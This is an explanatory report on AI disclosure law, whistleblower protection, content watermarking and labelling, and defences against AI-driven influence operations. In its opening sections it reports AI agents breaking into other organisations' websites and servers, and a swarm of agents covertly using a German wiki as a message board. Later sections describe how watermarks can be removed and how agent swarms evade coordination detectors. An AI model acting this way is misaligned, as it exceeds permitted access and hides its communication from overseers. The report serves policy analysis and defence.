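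SB 53 probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the breach. The agent caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion of damage, and it broke into somebody else's website rather than deceiving its own developer. Even if the law had covered the breach, the deadline would have run from discovery, so the first 54 days wouldn't have counted, and the report would have gone to California. A 72-hour rule that covered such breaches and required notice to the victim would have cut up to 26 days from the 29 that followed discovery, but it wouldn't have made OpenAI look for the breach sooner.

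The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Those reports go to regulators, not the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. That article concerns another case that OpenAI was slow to disclose, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI argued that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. The Next Web thought this argument had some merit, because a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit any of the code's categories well.

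The Australian government had its own reasons to control the news, as its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The public can now read the timeline because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and a minister tabled them in parliament. In the United States, Congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI in August asking for the logs of several incidents disclosed in July. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company hadn't released the logs. A letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

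### The OpenAI dismissals

Disclosure also depends on employees who will speak up, because a regulator can't ask about an incident it has never heard of. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

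OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

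The three replied in a four-page letter. They denied telling a news site about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Korbak said managers had told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the reason given for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

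Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The documents from Canberra are a partial exception, but they came from a government, not OpenAI.

SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is correct. The law forbids retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, a group that probably includes safety researchers. But it protects only what they tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act, so it doesn't cover reports to outside auditors or journalists. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

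The protection is strong where it applies. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can temporarily halt the retaliation, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

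Twenty House Democrats have since asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). In the longer term, there may be fewer potential whistleblowers to protect. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI systems could replace government employees who might have opposed an abuse of power, and that those systems may have no good way to report one.

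### Evidence that scrutiny changes conduct

The state laws are too new for anybody to have measured their effects, so the best evidence comes from outside AI. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) examines local governments in the United States after a local newspaper closed. Their borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 hundredths of a percentage point, or about $650,000 per bond issue, and government wages and deficits rose too. The paper concludes that local economic decline didn't explain the change, so a newspaper can apparently save a town money even if few residents read its budget coverage.

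In an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Involving more villagers in monitoring had little effect on average. This suggests disclosure to people with the skill and authority to check may achieve more than disclosure to everyone.

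It also matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some readings. The auditors became more truthful and the plants polluted less. Illinois will have AI developers retain their own auditors, which is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

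These studies make it plausible that AI companies would behave better under scrutiny, but the studies concern things an outsider can measure, such as the materials in a road or the smoke from a chimney. An unreleased model leaves few traces outside the company, so an AI auditor depends much more on what the company chooses to disclose. The studies also measured money and pollution, not whether people could understand or resist a concentration of power.

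### Better tools for legislatures, courts and journalists

Access to records isn't enough if there are too many for people to read. No human team could read the billions of runs in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Hadshar expects rich organisations to increase their advantage in analysing records like these, because they will be able to pay for millions of AI copies to work on a question. She also thinks competition may favour other AI capabilities over tools for understanding events, so those tools could arrive late.

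Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing AI capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. A legislative committee might use a company's best model to search the company's disclosures for contradictions, and a court might use it to check an expert's evidence. But both would depend on a supplier they are supposed to scrutinise. They would need a contract that the supplier couldn't cancel at will, and somebody would have to test the model for hidden bias. Giving more groups access also creates more opportunities for theft or misuse.

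SB 53 includes a related but more modest measure, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and computing power isn't the same as access to the best models. Nobody appears to have tested whether a legislature or court with better AI holds the powerful to account more effectively.

Forecasting tools are meant to help with the problem of speed. A committee could ask how likely a company is to automate most of its research within a year, and watch the estimate change as news arrives. In one relevant trial, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park, Karger and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast the answers to six questions. Those with an advanced AI assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions. An assistant designed to be overconfident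 helped about as much as one designed to forecast well. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the assistant designed to forecast well improved accuracy by 41%, compared with 29% for the overconfident one. Today's models are far stronger, but the trial didn't test whether officials make better decisions when they have better forecasts.

Automated investigation tools would gather material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, building permits and company filings, and flag inconsistencies for a person to check. The research group Epoch AI already uses satellite images and permits to estimate the size of AI data centres. These estimates can show how much computing power a company has, but not how the company uses it. A government could also use the same tools to investigate a journalist's sources or the organisers of a protest.

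### The security argument for secrecy

Secrecy sometimes protects the public. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described an unpatched hole in a government server, and publishing it immediately would have shown attackers where to look. California's legislators exempted incident reports from the public records law because such details could threaten public safety or hamper the response. A full account of how a model could help build a weapon, or how a company guards its weights, would be dangerous for much longer than details of a server flaw.

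A disclosure rule can delay publication of a short-lived danger until somebody has fixed the problem. For a lasting danger, a company could publish its conclusion, such as that a model gives expert help with pathogens, without the instructions. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted text for five years, so a later investigation could check whether they had removed dangerous information or something embarrassing.

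Some information will have to stay confidential, so it matters who receives it. One proposal is to report it to several independent bodies. As a made-up example, suppose each body has a 30% chance of ignoring a serious report or giving in to pressure to bury it, and a 2% chance of leaking it. If the bodies act independently, reporting to three instead of one cuts the chance that the report goes nowhere from 30% to 2.7%, but raises the chance of a leak from 2% to 5.9%. Three agencies that answer to the same president might all obey the same order, which would push the 2.7% back towards 30%. An auditor, a court and a committee with members from rival parties would be harder to silence together.

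California and New York each have incident reports sent to a single office, which may share them. Illinois will have them sent to both its emergency management agency and its separately elected Attorney General. But citizens can't act on a report that only officials have read, so at least one recipient would also need the power to publish the essentials even if the company objects.

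## Marking where content came from

If somebody leaked a recording of the merger talks in Hadshar's story, it would circulate alongside fakes made by people on both sides. Marking should help viewers tell the real recording from the fakes. An AI system puts a signal in whatever it produces, and a social media platform reads the signal and shows viewers a label saying that AI made the post.

### From the generator to the viewer

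The signal can be stored alongside the content or within it. Provenance data is stored alongside it and records a file's origin and later edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, the software that makes or edits a file signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. The signature also covers the file's contents, so anybody can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

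The check depends on the exact contents, so ordinary handling, such as resizing a picture, compressing it, taking a screenshot or uploading it to a platform, can strip the record or make it invalid, as Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) explain in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*.

A watermark is a set of tiny changes to the content's pixels, sound or choice of words. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. A watermark usually holds much less information than a signed record, but it can be used to find a lost record in a database. Software can also compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the picture itself, and search the database for a near match.

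Neither method is reliable enough to make up for losing the record. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested openly available tools on altered copies of images, at least one of the two methods worked on 69% of the copies. False matches are also a problem because they attach the wrong history to a picture. If a database held a million records and each comparison had a 1 in 10 million chance of a false match, about one in ten searches for an unregistered picture would return a wrong record.

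| Step | What it needs | How the signal gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system marks its output | A developer that chooses to add a mark, or has to | Some systems, including some open models, add none |
| The file travels | Apps that preserve the mark | Screenshots and compression break signed records, and heavy alteration weakens watermarks |
| The platform checks the upload | An intact mark that its software can read | The platform doesn't look for that kind of mark |
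| The platform shows a label | A decision to tell users what it found | The label appears only in the post's description |
| The viewer interprets the label | A label that people notice and understand | People take "AI" to mean "false", or no label to mean "real" |

### The statistics of a text watermark

A text watermark has to rely on word choice, because text has no pixels to adjust. SynthID-Text marks text by running a kind of tournament between possible next words.

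In a simplified version, a secret key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next word, as if by tossing a coin. The model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities and writes the one with the higher score, or either one if the scores are equal. Two different candidates both score 0 a quarter of the time, so the chance of writing a word that scores 1 rises from half to three quarters. If the model draws the same word twice, the chance stays at half.

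Suppose the model draws the same word twice half the time. On average, 62.5% of the words in watermarked text will then score 1, compared with 50% in ordinary text. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and count the 1s. In 100 words, ordinary text will average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Watermarked text will average 62.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations higher, and about 1 in 160 ordinary passages would score that high by chance. In 400 words, the averages are 200 for ordinary text and 250 for watermarked text. The standard deviation for ordinary text is then 10, so only about one ordinary passage in three million would reach 250.

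Computer code leaves the model much less choice of words. If two draws from the model give the same word 95% of the time, 400 words of watermarked code will contain about 205 words that score 1, which is too close to the 200 expected by chance to tell apart.

Detection is weaker in practice than the first example suggests. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake, it caught 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. On code it did little better than chance. The public release also includes a trained detector, which the paper didn't test and which might do better.

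At those rates, if a newspaper received 1,000 letters about the merger, each 400 tokens long, and a watermarking model had written 100 of them, the detector would catch 56 to 59 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. It would also miss every letter written with another company's model, because it has only one company's key. A flagged letter might still be a person's own writing, since a chatbot can add the watermark when it edits the text.

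Watermarks mostly survive light editing but not a thorough rewrite or a translation. A theoretical result also shows that anyone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that doesn't degrade the text. Watermarks are therefore better at identifying AI output that no one is trying to disguise than at stopping a determined propagandist.

### Which assurances outsiders can check

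In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text, using a method based on SynthID-Text, and that users would not be able to turn it off. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024. Some users objected that the watermark would spoil Claude's code and secretly identify them. Critics disagreed about whether it was useless because anyone could remove it or impossible to escape. A tool that claimed to remove it received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

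Anthropic gave five assurances in reply, and Nemecek and colleagues sorted them by what it would take to settle them. The assurance that the watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens is correct, and it is the only one that outsiders can fully check on Claude itself.

Two more assurances are that readers can't perceive the watermark and that it has no practical effect on quality. Outsiders can test these on the published method but not on Claude. Nemecek and colleagues found that watermarking changed the answers to 500 prompts no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed. On 364 programming problems, one model did equally well with and without the watermark, while the other's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. Anthropic hasn't published the settings it uses, so these results don't show how Claude behaves. Anthropic could settle this by releasing matched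 answers from Claude with the watermark on and off. Testing the fourth assurance, that the watermark survives light editing, would require access to Anthropic's own detector.

The fifth is that the watermark can't identify a person, an organisation or a conversation. No outside experiment can confirm or refute this. The published method contains no information about the user, but a company could give each customer a different key and then see which key matched a given text. It could then trace an anonymous leaflet against the merger, or a whistleblower's letter, if the writer had polished it with the company's chatbot. There is no evidence that Anthropic or Google does this. Nemecek and colleagues want independent auditors to inspect how companies assign their keys, but no organisation is accredited to do it.

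Anthropic also plans to run the detection service itself, so someone wrongly flagged as having used Claude could dispute the result only with the company's own tool.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to disclose AI content between the companies that provide AI systems and the people who use them. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text as amended, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Users who make a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, must tell viewers that it is artificial no later than their first exposure to it. Users must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial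 responsibility for it.

*Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's answers to common questions, adds important limits. A hidden mark doesn't count as telling viewers. Source code is outside the marking duty, although Nemecek and colleagues treat it as covered. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, so a volunteer who faked a video at home of a regulator praising the merger would not have to label it, though a lobbying firm would. A newspaper would not have to label an AI-written editorial that its editor had checked. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

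These duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking. It didn't delay marking for newer systems or visible disclosure for anyone. The extension has expired, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, but all the audits described below took place before it did.

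A voluntary code of practice fills in the technical details. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) reports that the code's second draft called for both a signed record and a watermark, and proposed standard icons for content that AI generated or modified. Article 50 doesn't require platforms to read any of these marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels as one way for the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society, but doesn't make them compulsory.

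California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on 2 August, applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, they must offer a free public tool for checking whether their own system created or altered an image, video or sound recording. The tool must show any data it finds about the system that produced the file but withhold personal data. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, providers must also put a hidden disclosure in what their systems create and offer users a visible one. These duties don't apply to text, as TechInformed notes in *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, so the Act is narrower than Europe's marking duty. California (2025) added a section requiring large platforms to detect standard provenance data.

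A journalist with a suspicious video may have to try one company's detector after another. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested thirteen companies in August 2026, soon after the rules took effect. Seven didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own AI tool. Even if every detector worked perfectly and found nothing, the video could still have come from a system that adds no mark.

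### How often platforms apply labels

For its first audit in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

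Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a similar test in September. They made 17 files with ten AI tools and uploaded them wherever the format allowed. Platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
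| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Labelling has probably improved, but the two tests used different AI tools, so Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% may partly reflect which files the researchers uploaded. Seventeen files are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

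In September, 15 of the 17 files carried a mark that free software could detect, so the AI tools weren't to blame for most of the missed labels. Instagram and X labelled OpenAI's files, but TikTok and YouTube did not. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors could read. Anyone who saves a post from one platform and uploads it to another may therefore pass on a file without its record of where it came from.

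Uploading fresh files tests the system under good conditions. To see what happens to fakes already in circulation, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found by searching for politically sensitive terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) carried a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be between about 20% and 48%. The deepfakes they found, including some from searches for AI-related terms, had a median of 160,000 views.

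The researchers counted a post as fake only if they could see clear signs that it was. Five posts they had marked as unclear or apparently genuine carried an AI label. The 43 cases therefore probably leave out the most convincing fakes, and nobody knows how often platforms label those.

Some labels are also easy to miss. Only 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's appeared directly on the post, and the rest were in the description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

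Platforms also remove AI content or reduce its visibility, in addition to labeling it. Sekwenz counted about 153 million reports of moderation decisions that platforms had filed under "synthetic media" with an EU database. About 130 million involved removal, 19 million involved reduced visibility, and 1.4 million involved labels. These figures count reports rather than separate posts, and they exclude any labels that platforms applied without filing a report. Still, they suggest that an audit of labels alone misses much of what platforms do about AI content.

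### Whether labels help when they appear

A label can describe a post's origin ("AI-generated") or warn that the post may mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues which found that both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts. But labels about origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Labels that warned of harm, or combined a warning with the origin, discouraged sharing more effectively.

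Warning labels require somebody to decide what is misleading. Software can add an origin label automatically when it finds a mark, so nobody has to judge the claims about the merger. But an origin label would also appear on an accurate campaign video with an AI-generated background, and not on a real photograph of a different company's protest. In those cases people need a separate kind of defence, a way to trace the evidence behind the claim.

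Viewers nevertheless treat origin labels as evidence about truth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose study LeeYouk also describes, found that labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. The labels also made people more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

That last effect suggests that labels could also raise belief in unlabelled fakes, since these look to viewers like human-made pictures. Platforms labelled about a third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, which leaves about two unlabelled fakes for every labelled one. Suppose each label cuts belief in a fake by 10 points and every fake gets the same number of views. If the labels also raised belief in each unlabelled fake by 5 points, the two effects would cancel out. If platforms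 labelled 90% of fakes, belief in each unlabelled one would have to rise by 90 points to cancel the benefit. Partial labelling may therefore help little, or even do harm, while nearly complete labelling would help a lot.

Some of the harm from a fake also persists when people know it is fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who found that deepfake videos continued to influence people despite a warning.

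Labels can also penalise people for being honest about using AI. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. One reason may be that audiences assume AI did all the work, an assumption that Altay and Gilardi linked to doubts about headlines labelled as AI-generated. Creators who expect this reaction have a reason to hide minor uses of AI.

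More detailed labels might solve this, but the early results are mixed. In one experiment that LeeYouk cites, news readers said they preferred detailed explanations of how a newsroom had used AI. The explanations led them to check sources more, but they trusted the articles less and were less willing to subscribe. LeeYouk built a feed where creators could show which parts of an image AI had changed and why, then tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. The viewers used this information, but even when they approved of a disclosure, they didn't always trust what the image showed.

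*Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) concludes that hidden marks are useful for finding bot networks and large volumes of automated posts, but that visible labels on individual works mislead people. The evidence supports part of this conclusion. Origin labels affect whether people think content is true, even though they give no information about its truth, but they also reduce belief in some false posts. All these findings concern posts and articles, and a notice telling people they are talking to an AI may work differently.

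### The liar's dividend

As deepfakes become better known, it becomes easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. For example, companies could claim that AI made a real leaked recording of their merger talks, without having to produce a fake themselves.

Viewers who believe such a denial may be reasoning sensibly. Suppose that 950 genuine recordings of misconduct and 50 fakes come out in a year. With no other information, a viewer should think any one of them 95% likely to be genuine. If AI tools raise the number of fakes to 1,000, that likelihood falls to 49%, even though the genuine recordings haven't changed. According to LeeYouk, dramatic AI images of wars and disasters may also make real footage look unconvincing by raising viewers' expectations.

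Marks on AI content don't solve this, because a missing mark doesn't show that a recording is real. Germani and Spitale also warn that someone could discredit genuine material by forging an AI watermark on it.

Another approach is to sign authentic material from the start. A camera that supports C2PA can attach a signed record when it takes a picture, and each editing program can add to it. California's Act will require makers of recording devices to offer the option of embedding such information, according to LegiPlex's summary of the bill. The signature shows that a particular device or organisation produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't rule out that the scene was staged or that the camera was pointing at a screen.

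In the same invented example, suppose that 40% of the genuine recordings carry a valid signature and that forgers get one onto 1% of the fakes. A signed recording is then 97% likely to be genuine. But an unsigned one is only 37% likely to be genuine, down from 49% before signing existed, because many of the genuine recordings are now in the signed group.

Marking would most help organizations that can sign everything they publish, such as a government press office, a large newspaper or the merging companies themselves, because forged announcements in their name would be easier to expose. But an employee who secretly recorded a meeting might have a phone too old to sign the recording, or might remove the provenance record because it could identify the device. The recording would then be easier to dismiss than it is today, and its credibility would depend on witnesses, other documents and journalists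 who could confirm the meeting without naming their source.

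## Keeping fake participants out of public debate

Marking shows where a post came from, but not how many people agree with it. A lobbying firm hired by the merging companies could run 1,000 accounts, each with a name, a face and a history of posts about football, and use them all to welcome the deal. Even if every post were true, readers would overestimate how many people were speaking.

Suppose the regulator in Hadshar's story holds a public consultation, and 700 of the 1,000 real respondents oppose the merger. If the firm adds 1,000 fake supporters, opposition falls from 70% to 35% (700 out of 2,000). If a check lets only 50 of the fakes through, opposition is about 67% (700 out of 1,050). But if the check lets 500 through, opponents still look like a minority, because 400 fakes are enough to produce an even split.

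Checks can also turn away real people. If this check also wrongly rejects 100 real people with a typical mix of views, the share opposed barely changes, at 66%. If all 100 are opponents, it drops to 63%.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that the commission received nearly 18 million fake comments. The methods were crude compared with what AI now allows. Letters to legislators are vulnerable too. The paper also cites a study in which legislators replied to AI-drafted emails almost as often as to emails that people had written.

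Many online opinion surveys pay whoever signs up. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. A few fake respondents can reverse the result of a close poll. If 765 of 1,500 real respondents oppose a merger and 735 support it, adding 31 fake supporters creates a majority in favor.

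The volume of submissions can also overwhelm officials. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* points out that the effort of writing a comment or filing an appeal used to keep submissions within what officials could read. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. With AI, each submission takes almost no effort, and agencies often have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. At two minutes each, a million comments would take one official working full time about 20 years to read.

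An agency can have AI sort the comments, but sorting errors then affect who gets heard. It could require longer forms or charge for priority handling, but this would favour organisations with money and staff, such as the merging companies.

### Swarms of AI agents

Earlier influence operations depended on human labour. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI removes many of the limits on such operations. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a common goal. The agents vary what they write, adapt to how people react, need little supervision and can operate on several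 platforms. For example, an agent might discuss gardening in a local group for months before mentioning the merger.

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. But widespread agreement is good evidence only if people formed their opinions independently, and 1,000 accounts run by one operator express only that operator's view. A swarm could also harass a whistleblower while appearing to be thousands of unconnected critics. It could also fill websites with text for AI companies to collect, so that future models repeat it. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network already appears to do this, since it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

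Much of this is still a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues stress that the harm depends on how platforms and governments respond.

### Finding and removing coordinated accounts

Platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Software records what each account posts and shares, and when, then compares accounts in pairs. If two unrelated users have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing the same obscure link in the same minute, the chance of three such matches is one in a billion. But 100,000 accounts make about five billion pairs, so about five innocent pairs would still match three times. The software must therefore require more matches or look for whole groups of similar accounts. Investigators can then check for other connections, such as a shared internet address, before the platform removes the accounts.

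Real supporters also coordinate, for instance when a union asks its members to post the same message at noon. Even a fairly accurate detector can flag many real people, because they vastly outnumber the fakes. If 10,000 of a platform's million accounts were fake, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 9,000 fakes and 9,900 real people.

AI agents can avoid obvious matches by varying their wording and timing. Platforms also have a financial reason not to search thoroughly for fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want laws requiring constant monitoring and public audits, with detectors tested against simulated swarms. Platforms would tell users when they flagged an account and have a process for correcting mistakes. Users could hide suspicious posts.

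A government could use such laws selectively against platforms it dislikes. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to keep adapting, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. They don't claim that detection can prevent it.

### What takedown reports show

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, is unusually useful because it looks at how far the operations spread.

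The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

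The operators also said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of a six-category scale of how far influence operations spread. It was the first operation OpenAI had rated that high, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

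The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts, NPR reports. That fits its earlier findings. In June 2026, OpenAI exposed two China-linked campaigns that had joined American debates about AI and gave them low ratings of 1 and 2, according to CyberScoop. A tool that detects coordinated accounts would probably have missed the articles and the school event, because real editors and teachers spread the material. Editors might have stopped the articles by checking their contributors' identities.

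Undiscovered operations may not be as weak as these. OpenAI can observe only the use of its own models, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several companies' models at different stages. OpenAI also cannot see what someone does with a downloaded model on their own computer. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped to get the Russians caught, so more careful operators may still be at work.

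The effects of the known cases are also hard to measure. The Russian operators took credit for events they hadn't caused, and counting likes and shares wouldn't reveal whether someone had privately approached an official.

The overlap between investigations could be used to estimate roughly how many operations they miss. Suppose one team finds 20 operations and another finds 30, with six found by both. The second team found 30% of the operations known to the first. If it finds the same share of all operations, there are about 100, and the two teams together have missed 56. The true number would be higher if the best-hidden operations escaped both teams.

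### How personhood credentials work

A website can ask each user to prove that they are a person instead of trying to detect fakes. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs for this, which are puzzles that people could solve and software couldn't. Software can now solve them, and checking phone numbers or email addresses doesn't help enough because they are too easy to collect in bulk. A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to one real person, without revealing who that person is.

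An issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity, first checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. It might ask for a passport or tax number, or scan the applicant's iris. The applicant then keeps the credential on a phone.

When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof shows that the user holds a valid credential from an accepted issuer and hasn't yet used it to open an account on the site, without revealing anything else. The site doesn't receive the user's name, and the issuer isn't told which site they visited.

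To enforce the limit of one account, the phone can combine a secret number with the site's name to compute a pseudonym. The result is always the same for the same site, so the site refuses a second registration, and a banned user can't return under a new name. Another site's name gives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person could open three accounts on a site that accepts three issuers. The lobbying firm would then need at least 334 people for its 1,000 fake supporters. Adler and colleagues accept this weakness because a single issuer would have too much power.

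The largest existing system is World, which scans people's irises. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that it had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and now has about 18 million verified people. That is around 0.2% of the world's population. These figures measure enrolment, and there doesn't appear to be a published trial of whether requiring such a credential reduces the number of fake participants on a website.

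Porcelli proposes building on the digital identity wallets that every EU member state must offer its residents. The wallet would prove a person's identity once, to a single issuer, and receive a limited supply of anonymous tokens to use on websites. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later. But this version gives websites no lasting pseudonym for each user, so they couldn't recognise a banned user who came back. The limit on tokens also depends on wallets restricting each person to one identity at the issuer, which they don't yet do.

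### Objections to personhood credentials

The main worry is that people will lose their anonymity. Dissidents and whistleblowers may stay silent if they think somebody can connect their posts to their passport. Unlinkable pseudonyms are meant to prevent this, but they protect only the credential, and a website can still recognise people by their browser or internet address. Checking whether a credential is still valid can also leak information if the website has to ask the issuer each time. *ShadowPath* (2026) describes a way to do the check on the holder's own device. People would also have to trust protections that few of them can inspect.

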